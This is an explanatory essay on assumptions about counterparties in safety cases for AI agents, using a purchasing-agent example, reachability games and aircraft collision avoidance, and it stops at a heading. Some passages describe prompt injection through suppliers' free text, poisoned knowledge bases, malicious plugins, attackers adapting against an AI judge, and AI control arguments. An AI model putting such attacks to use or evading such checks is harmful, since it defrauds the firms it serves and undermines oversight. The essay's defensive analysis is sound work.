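# How much adversary modeling a safety case for an AI agent needs

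## What a safety case assumes about other agents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Regulators require companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms to write safety cases, and developers of advanced AI began writing them in about 2024. Much of the evidence concerns the system itself, such as how often a valve sticks or how a program behaves in tests. That is rarely enough for an AI agent, an AI system that chooses and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, because the outcome also depends on the people and other agents it meets. A counterparty is any of these people or agents whose behavior affects whether the agent is safe. A safety case for an agent therefore rests on an assumption about how counterparties behave, which can be as mild as that they will carry on as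 they always have or as severe as that they intend to do damage.

Consider a manufacturer that hands the buying of its packaging to an AI agent. The agent asks approved suppliers for quotes, haggles with the agents that the suppliers have set up to answer, and places orders worth about £1.2 million a year at market prices. The company and its figures are invented, the situation less so: *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) discusses markets in which an agent deals with other, potentially untrusted agents instead of a trusted user. The manufacturer's safety case opens with a top claim, which everything else in the case has to support:

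> When the agent buys packaging from approved suppliers, overpayment and fraud together cost the company no more than £60,000 a year.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results or operating data, and an argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. Suppose the manufacturer's records show that it lost less than £60,000 in total across the past year's 500 negotiations. Those records are evidence about last year. To support a claim about next year, the argument also needs the premise that suppliers' agents will keep bargaining as they did. This assumption about counterparties is easy to leave unstated. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation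 (ONR), in *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, says that a safety case should identify its key assumptions, give the basis for each, and show how sensitive its conclusions are to them.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, and the safety case must answer or accept it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, in March the agent paid twice the market price for pallets. An undercutting defeater removes the grounds for believing the claim, which may still be true. For example, in June the largest supplier replaced its agent, so most of the 500 records describe an agent that it no longer uses. Wrong assumptions about counterparties mostly lead to undercutting defeaters. No harm has happened yet and every test result is still accurate,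 but the results no longer describe the suppliers the agent meets.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter style of safety case, makes a documented search for defeaters part of the work, partly to counter confirmation bias in people whose job is to build a case for the system. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat a claim with an open defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it, until the developers refute the defeater or accept it as a residual doubt. One unanswered question about the supplier's new agent is therefore enough to leave the manufacturer without a complete safety case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why each doubt was raised or dismissed, the assumption underneath it and its potential impact, so that reviewers can reopen the matter when circumstances change.

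### From reactors to AI systems

Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to the 1957 Windscale fire, in which a plutonium-producing reactor burned for several hours. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the safety case was formally introduced in the same industry in 1965. The standard British nuclear site licence still requires its holder to produce an adequate safety case, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) explains.

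Feakins, Habli and Morgan also discuss safety cases in AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Feakins and colleagues are fairly critical of the result. In their view, AI researchers borrowed the name and the notation but tend to wait until a model is finished and then argue that tests found nothing dangerous, whereas an engineer's safety case covers a system from design to decommissioning. Lee and colleagues attribute more of the difficulty to the AI systems themselves. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and a firm that builds on another company's model may see it change without notice. For a purchasing agent, both its own model and its suppliers' models can change this way.

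*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, makes two quite different assumptions about other agents. It asks developers to justify what they assume about the deployment setting, and one of its examples assumes good behavior, namely that companies with permission to train a model further will follow the terms of service. It also describes control arguments, which claim that outside restraints would stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe. For these, it assumes that some users and models pursue their best available strategy for causing one. Both assumptions may be reasonable in context, but they need very different evidence.

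### Three assumptions, and who chooses last

Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, and let $b$ be the counterparty's behavior. Let $L(\pi, b)$ be the expected loss when the agent interacts with the counterparty, and $\ell$ the largest loss that the top claim allows.

The **passive assumption** holds the counterparty's behavior itself fixed. Suppliers follow some habit $b_0$ whatever the agent does, and the developers have to show that

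$$L(\pi, b_0) \le \ell.$$

An assumption about another agent's habit can be passive even if the habit involves chance. For example, a supplier might refuse 60% of first offers, and the assumption is passive as long as that rate stays the same when the AI agent's policy changes. Under a passive assumption, the developers choose last, so they can study the habit and then pick the policy that does best against it.

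The **reactive assumption** holds the counterparty's aims fixed and lets its behavior move. Counterparties respond to the agent in pursuit of their own aims, which do not include harming it. If $r(\pi)$ is the response that a supplier with those aims makes to the policy $\pi$, the developers have to show that

$$L(\pi, r(\pi)) \le \ell.$$

When a counterparty chooses its behavior after the agent's policy is set, any change to that policy can change how the counterparty behaves. Records of how the old policy performed are therefore not enough to establish how a new one will perform.

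The **adversarial assumption** holds fixed only a behavior bound $B$, a stated limit on what a counterparty can do, such as a maximum speed, a budget or a level of access. The counterparty again chooses last, and within the bound it may choose whatever is worst for safety. The developers have to show that

$$L(\pi, b) \le \ell \quad \text{for every } b \text{ in } B.$$

A proof of this needs no forecast of what suppliers want.

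If $B$ contains both the habit $b_0$ and the response $r(\pi)$, the adversarial claim implies the other two. Neither the passive nor the reactive claim implies the other, because an agent's reaction can make the outcome better or worse than its habit would. A driver who brakes to let a merging car in makes the road safer than a model that assumes the driver never brakes. A supplier who notices that the buyer always gives in charges more than the average supplier did last year.

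The strength of the adversarial claim also depends on its bound. If $B$ contains only the behavior $b_0$, the claim is the same as the passive one. If $B$ is wide enough to let the supplier move money out of the company's account directly, no purchasing agent can satisfy the claim, however well its developers built it. ONR wants nuclear safety cases to be suitably conservative without "excessive pessimism", and an agent's developers face the same trade-off when they choose $B$.

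### What "adversarial" leaves open

A threat model needs to state an adversary's aims, knowledge, abilities and resources. Without a threat model, a reader cannot tell what "safe against adversaries" covers.

*Possible actions.* The supplier's agent might only be able to enter a price and a delivery date in a form, or it might be able to attach files or send free text, which the purchasing agent's language model might mistake for instructions. Each possibility gives a different $B$, and evidence that the purchasing agent is safe when the supplier's agent can only fill in the form is almost no evidence that it is safe when that agent can send free text.

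What an attacker knows about an agent affects which attacks it can carry out. A supplier who knows the agent's price ceiling can hold out for exactly that figure instead of having to probe for it. A supplier who can run a copy of the agent can test tricks in private until one works, then use it once on the real agent. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker who can inject content into agents' inputs, poison entries in their knowledge base and publish malicious plugins, but who knows nothing about the AI model that acts as judge in the defense. The paper also assumes that the attacker does not adapt, and it leaves attackers who keep refining their inputs against a known judge to future work. Such attackers are one kind of adaptive adversary, an adversary that studies the deployed system and changes its behavior to defeat it. The omission is regrettable,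 but the paper makes clear which attackers its results cover.

*Aim.* A thief wants payment for goods that never arrive. A competitor might want the manufacturer's packaging line to stand idle, and might spend money to make that happen. The top claim covers only overpayment and fraud, so it could still be true even if the competitor succeeded completely. Writing down each adversary's aim would help the manufacturer notice this gap.

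An adversary with more resources can have a much better chance of success against the same agent with the same flaw. Suppose a supplier's trick works on one message in a thousand, and each message is an independent try. Ten messages give the supplier about a 1% chance of success, and a thousand give about 63%. For the same reason, a red team (the people or AI systems assigned to play the adversary in a test) represents real attackers only as far as its effort and knowledge match theirs.

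### Why malice was somebody else's job

Most older safety cases did not include threat models. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes safety and security as disciplines with separate regulations, standards and cultures. Roughly, safety protects the environment from the system, and security does the reverse. British nuclear regulation still separates the two. The Office for Nuclear Regulation applies its safety principles only to nuclear safety and judges security by its *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022).

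This division made sense. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail, and publishing a pump's maintenance schedule does not make it fail more often. They can also multiply the failure probabilities of independent barriers. If two such barriers each fail once in a thousand demands, both fail together once in a million. But a saboteur who can disable one barrier may be able to disable the other at the same time, in which case the one-in-a-million estimate no longer applies.

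Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud argued that the "air gap" between control systems and outside networks was often a myth, and that safety systems had come to run on commodity hardware and software. This undercut another reason engineers had for discounting malice, which was that control systems were isolated and ran on bespoke equipment. But safety and security were never entirely separate. The three acknowledge that, under existing standards, safety analysts were already supposed to consider malevolent acts.

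Security-informed safety is a proposal to go through an existing safety case claim by claim and ask what malice would change. The example is an outline case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, whose top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service. The revised case adds an explicit threat model to the description of the device's environment, including the nature of the attackers and their resources. It also adds a claim that the device does not leak information that would help an attack. The claim that the delivered device is equivalent to the one evaluated keeps its wording, but now has to cover tampering before delivery. The claim that the device will stay safe has to allow for attackers becoming more capable, which may shorten the equipment's working life.

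Malicious intent can add hazards to a safety case as well as change the likelihood of existing ones. The 2013 paper's rule is that "the hazards remain the same", while judgments of likelihood may change because the threat model is no longer benevolent. This rule is useful but a little too simple, because the paper's own tables add hazards that come from leaked information. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, by Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, contains a clearer exception, a safety case for a takeaway coffee cup reworked for malicious intent. The original case assumed that the cup had no toxic material built into it, so that the analysis could concentrate on burns. Malice breaks that assumption, so poisoning becomes a relevant hazard, and Bandur and colleagues add claims about restricted storage, protection from tampering and vetted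 staff. In this example, rereading the assumptions uncovered more than revising the likelihoods would have.

### A malicious cause in a vehicle's hazard log

In guidance published by the University of York, *Impact of security on safety*, by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, applies this method to a self-driving golf cart. It uses a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, in which a team goes through the flows of data in a design with a list of guidewords, such as "no action", and asks what could cause each deviation and what harm could follow. In the security-informed version, the team includes security experts and also considers malicious acts as possible causes.

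*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the project report behind the guidance, includes a row from the resulting log. The deviation is that no image arrives from the camera. The log lists two causes, hardware failure and tampering with the lens, and the same hazard for both, an unnecessary emergency stop by the cart. Two mitigations already existed, a cross-check against the cart's laser range sensor and a set of checks before each test. The team recommended adding diagnostics for a dead camera feed and for image quality.

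The possibility of tampering makes the image-quality check hard to leave out. A camera with tape over its lens can keep sending images, so it would pass a test for a dead feed. An attacker can also choose when a failure happens, whereas hardware fails at no particular moment. Someone who could send false data to the cart's planning software could trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction, as the York guidance points out, even though the emergency stop is supposed to be the safe response.

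The team also assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone can buy one and practice on it once it is on sale. This reasoning relies on access, not on a record of past attacks, and it would also apply to an AI agent built on a model that anyone can rent. It supports assumptions about attackers' knowledge and ability, but not about how many there are or what they want. The exercise was also limited because the cart was a research vehicle that its builders had not developed to any automotive standard, and because a Hazop collects expert judgment about what could happen without measuring how often an attack would work.

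Joint arguments of this kind are still uncommon. Twelve years after the 2013 paper, the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) found little guidance on how to structure one and proposed its own framework. Research on AI agents is similarly split. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how researchers validate agents, classified 61 safety papers and found that 23 covered only functional safety, 29 covered only adversarial security and 9 covered both.

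### Three versions of the purchasing agent's case

The manufacturer's top claim allows a loss of £60,000 a year. Suppose the agent opens each negotiation at the market price, raises its offer by 2% of that price whenever the supplier refuses, and stops at 15% above market.

Under the passive assumption, the 500 records provide most of the evidence the case needs. Last year's suppliers refused twice on average before they accepted, so the agent paid about 4% over the market price. On £1.2 million that comes to £48,000, which leaves £12,000 for fraud, and the records contain no fraud. The remaining requirements are statistical: enough negotiations, a fair sample of them, and some check that the suppliers and their software are the same as before.

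This argument fails under the reactive assumption. A supplier who wants a higher price, and loses nothing by refusing, will refuse until the agent stops raising its offer. The overpayment then becomes 15%, or £180,000, which is three times the limit, without any supplier acting dishonestly. The manufacturer could not have found this danger in the records if suppliers had not yet worked out the rule. It therefore needs evidence about what suppliers want and what they lose by refusing, and trials against negotiating agents that can learn from the purchasing agent over many rounds. It has to repeat those trials whenever the policy changes. It also should not presume that the agent will cope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers do not currently train agents based on language models for strategic interaction with competing or adversarial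 agents.

For the adversarial version, the manufacturer first writes its threat model. The supplier's agent can send any text or file through the quotation channel, and the supplier can ship bad goods or none. The supplier wants money, and it has one approved account and unlimited messages. The threat model also assumes that the supplier knows the policy of the manufacturer's agent, including the ceiling, so the safety case doesn't need a separate claim that the agent keeps its ceiling secret.

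Against such a supplier, trials can show that the testers found no successful trick, but not that none exists. It is easier to limit what a fooled agent can do. Suppose the payment system, which the agent cannot alter, rejects any price more than 5% above an independent market quote, caps the year's orders at £1.2 million at market prices, and releases money only after warehouse staff have accepted the goods. Then the worst loss is 5% of £1.2 million, or £60,000, whatever the supplier's agent writes.

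Most of the evidence now concerns the payment system and the warehouse, including who can edit the market quotations and how reliably staff spot a short delivery. The safety case has to state that a bribed warehouse worker lies outside $B$. The commercial drawback is that the agent cannot buy any packaging in a year when honest suppliers all want 8% more than the quotation.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that some pairs of agents are each safe on every input but form an unsafe system when they exchange messages. A supplier's safety case for its own agent would therefore not be enough in general. The evidence has to cover the two agents together or rest on safeguards that hold whatever the other agent does, such as the payment limits.

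The word "approved" in the manufacturer's top claim largely determines whether it needs the adversarial version. A contracted supplier that stands to lose years of trade gives some reason to make the reactive assumption, and the approval process is the evidence for it. Without that process, the agent would be dealing with strangers. For agents in such open environments, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assuming that any counterparty may be adversarial, even if it seems cooperative at first.

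## Aircraft collision avoidance: computing the worst case

In the purchasing example, the payment limit made the worst case easy to calculate as 5% of £1.2 million. The worst case is harder to compute for two aircraft, because what a pilot can do in the next minute depends on where both aircraft are and on what the other pilot does in the meantime. Control engineers can often still compute it. The designers of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, had good reasons to optimize it for the encounters that pilots are likely to meet.

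### Games of pursuit

The worst-case method grew out of differential games, in which two players steer continuously and want opposite things. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed the theory in the 1950s. His best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian. The car is faster but turns in wide circles, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. Whether the pedestrian can keep dodging depends on the two speeds, the car's turning circle and how close the car has to come.

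Isaacs calculated capture regions, the starting positions from which the pursuer can force a capture however well the evader plays. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, applied the idea to safety by treating the agent as the evader and a capture as a failure, so the capture region is the set of states the agent must avoid.

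The pursuer can stand for something that isn't hostile, such as another pilot, a gust of wind or an error in the model. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a disturbance does not really react to the controller. But one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller does, so a design that withstands a clever opponent also withstands that disturbance.

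### From a margin to a value

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the capture region by solving an equation. Let $x$ be the state, for example the positions and headings of two aircraft. The agent chooses a control $u$ and the counterparty chooses an input $d$, each within stated limits. The dynamics give the rate at which the state changes:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d).$$

The limits on $d$ are the behavior bound, applied at every moment.

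The computation also needs a margin $l(x)$, which is negative in the failure set and positive outside it. For aircraft that must stay 100 m apart, the margin can be the distance between them minus 100 m. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin that occurs between time $t$ and the final time $T$ if the agent plays to keep that smallest margin as large as possible and the counterparty plays to make it as small as possible. If $V$ is positive, the agent can stay safe whatever the counterparty does, but if $V$ is negative, the counterparty can force a failure.

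To compute $V$, start at the end. At time $T$ there is no future left, so $V = l$. A short time $\delta$ earlier, the smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one still to come:

$$V(x,t) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_u \min_d V\big(x + \delta f(x,u,d),\ t+\delta\big) \Big\}.$$

Subtracting $V(x,t)$ from both sides and letting $\delta$ shrink towards zero gives the equation

$$\min\Big\{\, l - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

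At every state and time, one of the two terms in the braces is zero. If $l - V$ is zero, the most dangerous moment is now. If the other term is zero, that moment lies ahead, and $V$ stays constant until then as long as both sides play their best. The solution can have kinks where the gradient $\nabla V$ does not exist, so mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution there. Mitchell and colleagues proved, for an equivalent form of the equation, that this solution gives exactly the capture region.

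### Who sees whose move

The order of the maximum and the minimum means that the agent picks $u$ first and the counterparty picks $d$ knowing $u$. Mitchell and colleagues let the counterparty respond to the agent's current input but not to its future ones.

The order in which the players choose can reverse the result. Suppose the margin changes at the rate $ud$, where the agent chooses $u$ and the counterparty chooses $d$, each either $-1$ or $1$. If the counterparty sees $u$ first, it picks the opposite sign and the margin falls by 1 every second. If the agent sees $d$ first, it picks the same sign and the margin rises by 1 every second. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, call the results of the two orders the lower and upper values of the game.

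For a safety case, it is better to let the counterparty see the agent's current move before choosing its own, as Mitchell and colleagues do. Any error this introduces makes the unsafe region too large, which reduces efficiency but not safety. For many vehicles, including two aircraft that each steer themselves, it introduces no error. The CMU Intent Lab explains that the counterparty gains nothing from seeing the agent's move when their inputs enter the dynamics as separate terms.

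### Three safe distances for the same two aircraft

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and can both turn instantly. The agent's aircraft flies at 50 m/s. The other, which aviation engineers call the intruder, flies at 60 m/s. They have to stay at least 100 m apart for the next 60 seconds, and the agent needs to know how far apart they must be at the start.

Suppose first, as a reactive assumption, that the intruder's pilot also wants to avoid a collision and turns away. The gap then grows by 110 m every second, so a starting distance just over 100 m is enough.

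Now suppose, passively, that the intruder holds a known straight course towards the place where the agent's aircraft starts. Running straight ahead of it is a poor plan, because the intruder is faster. The agent should slip off to one side. If it flies at an angle $\theta$ to the intruder's course, it moves sideways at $50\sin\theta$ while the intruder gains on it at $60 - 50\cos\theta$. Seen from the intruder, the agent's aircraft follows a straight line, and from a starting distance $D$ the closest approach is

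$$D \cdot \frac{50 \sin\theta}{\sqrt{(50\sin\theta)^2 + (60 - 50\cos\theta)^2}}.$$

The fraction reaches its maximum of $5/6$ when $\cos\theta = 5/6$, an angle of about 34°. No curved path gives a larger fraction. The agent therefore needs a starting distance of $D = 120$ m, so that $\tfrac{5}{6}D = 100$ m. The closest approach comes after 2 seconds.

An intruder that pursues the agent is much worse. The agent's best response is to fly directly away, but the intruder follows and closes the gap by 10 m every second. Over 60 seconds it gains 600 m, so the aircraft have to start 700 m apart to still be 100 m apart at the end.

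The equation gives the same distance. Let $x$ be the arrow from the intruder to the agent's aircraft, so that $f = u - d$ and $l = |x| - 100$. The solution is

$$V(x,t) = |x| - 100 - 10\,(60 - t).$$

The gradient of $V$ with respect to position is a vector of length 1 that points from the intruder to the agent. The agent's motion can add at most 50 to the rate of change of $V$, and the intruder's can subtract 60, for a net rate of $-10$. This cancels the time derivative of $V$, which is $+10$. The term $l - V$ equals $10(60-t)$, which is never negative and reaches zero at the final time, so $V$ equals $l$ there, as required. At the start, $V$ is zero where $|x| = 700$.

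Without a time limit, no starting distance keeps the agent safe from a pursuing intruder. The intruder comes within 100 m after $(D-100)/10$ seconds, which is about 2 hours and 47 minutes even if the aircraft start 100 km apart. If the agent's aircraft were as fast as the intruder, a starting distance of just over 100 m would keep it safe indefinitely.

An agent that relied on the passive assumption and started at 120 m would have no margin. After 2 seconds the intruder is exactly 100 m away, and if its pilot then turns to follow, the agent immediately loses the required separation.

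### The worst case in real air traffic

Real aircraft cannot turn instantly. In the game that Mitchell and colleagues solved, each aircraft flies in a plane at a fixed speed and steers by changing its turn rate, up to a limit. The state consists of the pursuer's position relative to the evader (two numbers) and its relative heading (one number). A computer stores $V$ on a three-dimensional grid and works backwards from the final time. In their test case, with two identical aircraft, the unsafe region eventually stops growing, but in the 60 m/s example it never does, because the pursuer is faster.

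Game theorists had already solved the identical-aircraft game exactly, so Mitchell and colleagues could check the program against about 240,000 points on the true boundary. The average error was under 3% of the width of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. They warn that the computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one, so a safety case that used these results would need a buffer at least as large as the largest error.

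They then tried the method on recorded high-altitude traffic, where controllers have to keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. They played the game twice for each pair of aircraft, once with each as pursuer, and took the speeds and turning limits from the traffic data. They counted a conflict if one aircraft entered the other's unsafe region. The method flagged a conflict between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and one from Anchorage to Los Angeles. In the recording, the first aircraft then descended, so they inferred that a controller had resolved the conflict.

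Across about 1,600 examples from the Oakland control center, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is few for a method that assumes every other aircraft is a pursuer. This doesn't show that the method protects against real pursuit, because no aircraft in the recordings was pursuing another. The method also suits high-altitude traffic because aircraft there have plenty of room, whereas in a crowd the same assumption can leave a robot with no safe move.

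### ACAS X and the average encounter

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft as straight lines to estimate when and how closely they will pass. It then calculates which maneuver would help, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds and accelerates the aircraft at 0.25 g.

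Those assumptions failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew obeyed an air traffic controller and descended too, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting the first crew's descent and advising the other crew to climb. Nobody meant any harm, but the first crew did something that the TCAS logic did not allow for.

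ACAS X is the intended successor, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and others. Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability. They assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Alerts carry a small cost, as do reversed or strengthened instructions. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision and finds the expected cost $J$ of each state:

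$$J(x) = \min_u \Big\{ c(x,u) + \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, u)\, J(x') \Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost of an action and $P$ is the probability of each next state $x'$. The agent minimizes because $J$ is a cost. The calculation resembles the one for $V$, but it averages over what the intruder might do instead of taking the worst case. In 2012 it took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. Once a second, the system on the aircraft estimates the state from its sensors and looks up the best action in the table.

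Rare behavior has little effect on an average. Suppose a near mid-air collision counts as 1,000 times as bad as an alert. An alert is then worth giving only if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one in a thousand. Pilots who deliberately fly at another aircraft are so rare that accounting for them would hardly change the table.

The designers wanted fewer unnecessary alerts, and a worst-case system would produce many. Suppose two aircraft are in level flight, 500 feet apart in height, and the lower pilot suddenly climbs with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. In the 5 seconds the upper pilot might take to respond, the lower aircraft gains 100 feet and reaches a closing speed of 40 feet per second. Even if the upper pilot then climbs with the same acceleration, the lower aircraft comes within 100 feet after another 7.5 seconds. To rule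 this out, the system would have to order a maneuver before the lower pilot had done anything unusual. Pilots who can see each other routinely pass with 500 feet of vertical separation, and such encounters already accounted for 51% of the TCAS advisories recorded in the United States over more than four years.

In simulation, the 2012 prototype of ACAS X cut collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. On approaches to parallel runways, however, it issued 38% more alerts than TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the model used to compute the table, which did not represent parallel approaches. Optimizing against a statistical model works well for the encounters the model includes, but someone has to keep checking for encounters it omits.

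The agent's own pilot is also a counterparty. In a simplified version of ACAS X that assumes pilots respond after exactly 5 seconds, the best policy gives no alert when less than 5 seconds remain, because the modeled pilot would have no time to act, even though a faster pilot would benefit from the warning. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can degrade when pilots don't respond as a fixed model assumes, and they replace that model with a range of possible responses. The full ACAS X model also assigns probability to many different delays.

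### How engineers checked ACAS X

Most of the evidence for ACAS X came from simulation. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe four sources of test encounters:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS
- encounters generated by a statistical model of US airspace, because near collisions are too rare to study from recordings alone
- simulations of particular procedures, some with deliberate mistakes by pilots or controllers
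- stress tests that went beyond anything in the radar data

After each round of tests, the team adjusted the logic and tested it again. ACAS X has since grown to include versions for drones and helicopters, and its developers have run billions of simulated flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing center MGHPCC.

Even billions of hours cannot cover every possible encounter, so other researchers tried to prove that the advisories are safe. They could not check the whole table directly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) explain in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that the table's core has 29,212,664 regions in five dimensions, which would produce at least half a trillion cases.

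The proofs describe safe regions, the positions and speeds from which following an advisory avoids a near mid-air collision. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of an early theorem: if an encounter starts in the safe region, and every new advisory is issued from within its own safe region, then no sequence of advisories ends in a collision. The theorem does not show that the table issues only such advisories.

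Early proofs also assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues instead modeled the intruder as an adversary. In their model with vertical maneuvers, it can change its vertical acceleration any number of times, up to a limit $c$. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the agent's pilot has to choose an acceleration first and keep to it. The winning strategy is to accelerate at $a_{lo} + c$, where $a_{lo}$ is the acceleration that the advisory assumes. The relative acceleration is then at least $a_{lo}$ whatever the intruder does.

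Cleaveland and colleagues assume an adversarial intruder so that they don't have to predict how a confused pilot might get in the way, as happened over Überlingen. They don't expect intruders to attempt a collision. However, this assumption can require hard maneuvers from the agent's pilot. For ordinary advisories, $a_{lo}$ is a quarter of gravity. If the intruder can also accelerate at a quarter of gravity, the agent's pilot may need half of gravity, twice what the FAA assumes. The theorem proves that a winning maneuver exists, but the safety case still needs evidence that pilots will fly it.

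### Small changes to the model

A worst-case guarantee holds only for the dynamics and bounds used to compute it. In the pursuit example, each extra 1 m/s of intruder speed adds 60 m to the safe distance. If the intruder can reach 70 m/s, the agent needs 1,300 m rather than 700 m. Engineers can take an aircraft's top speed from its design, but for road users they have to rely more on observed behavior, which makes the bound much easier to dispute.

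Errors in the dynamics can be just as serious. Suppose the agent's aircraft is flying straight at the intruder and takes 5 seconds to begin its turn. The gap shrinks at 110 m/s during the delay, a loss of 550 m, and by another 550 m over the remaining 55 seconds of pursuit. The safe distance for the same intruder rises from 700 m to 1,200 m.

The method can also be too pessimistic. Mitchell and colleagues note that it treats an unknown constant, such as an aircraft's weight, as something an opponent can change from moment to moment.

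The computation grows quickly as aircraft are added. The state of the two-aircraft game has three numbers, so a grid with 100 points for each needs a million values. A third aircraft adds three more numbers and raises the total to a trillion. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues found four or five dimensions slow but feasible. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some larger problems into small ones. Splitting allowed a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone to be solved exactly, but it works only when the dynamics separate in the right way.

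### Neural networks in place of the grid

DeepReach, a widely used neural method, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates $V$ for any state and time. It samples states and adjusts the network until its output nearly satisfies the equation there. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, instead train on the step-by-step form of the equation, and they report accurate values on problems with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a safety filter for a small racing car with more than 16,000 sensor inputs, far more than a grid could handle, and it avoided collisions on a physical car in real time.

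With the networks, the location of the boundary is no longer certain. In the pursuit example, the true value at 690 m is $-10$ m. A network whose estimate is 30 m too high would output $+20$ m, and the position would be classified as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) observe in *ConDR* that DeepReach's training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so it can produce dangerous errors as often as harmless ones.

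Their own method, ConDR, biases the errors towards caution. It trains the network to satisfy a stricter equation, with a safety margin $\epsilon$ on the rate of change. They prove that the exact solution of this equation is never above the true value, and is at most $\epsilon\tau$ below it when time $\tau$ remains. In the pursuit example, a margin of 1 m/s would move the boundary from 700 m to 760 m, the same boundary as for an intruder flying at up to 61 m/s. On the two-aircraft game and three larger systems with up to 13 dimensions, ConDR missed fewer unsafe states and led to fewer collisions than the two methods they compared it with.

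The proof concerns the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. Givens and colleagues show how to enlarge the unsafe region enough to cover the network's largest error, but they can only estimate that error from a finite sample, because finding it for certain would mean checking every state. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, search for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe and use them to retrain it. Their safety filter had no violations in real racing experiments. This is useful evidence that the method works, but the races tested only some of what a determined opponent might try.

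In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) attach a probability to the guarantee. Their network updates a robot's safe region as new obstacles appear, and they test starting states drawn at random from that region. If 688 states all pass, for example, they can be 99.9% confident that at least 99% of the region is safe. Each test still assumes worst-case disturbances, but an opponent who can influence where an encounter starts might steer it into the other 1%. A safety case that relies on such a figure therefore also needs evidence about who or what determines the starting state.

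## Automated driving: bounds on what is reasonably foreseeable

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway is surrounded by other cars and cannot rule out a crash if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car can avoid such positions altogether only by staying in the parking lot. A worst-case computation like the one for aircraft would lead to the same conclusion if it allowed other drivers to do anything their cars physically can.

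Developers of automated cars therefore limit the worst case to behavior that is reasonably foreseeable. This is still an adversarial assumption, but the bound depends on what drivers tend to do as well as what their cars can do.

### The assumptions in IEEE 2846

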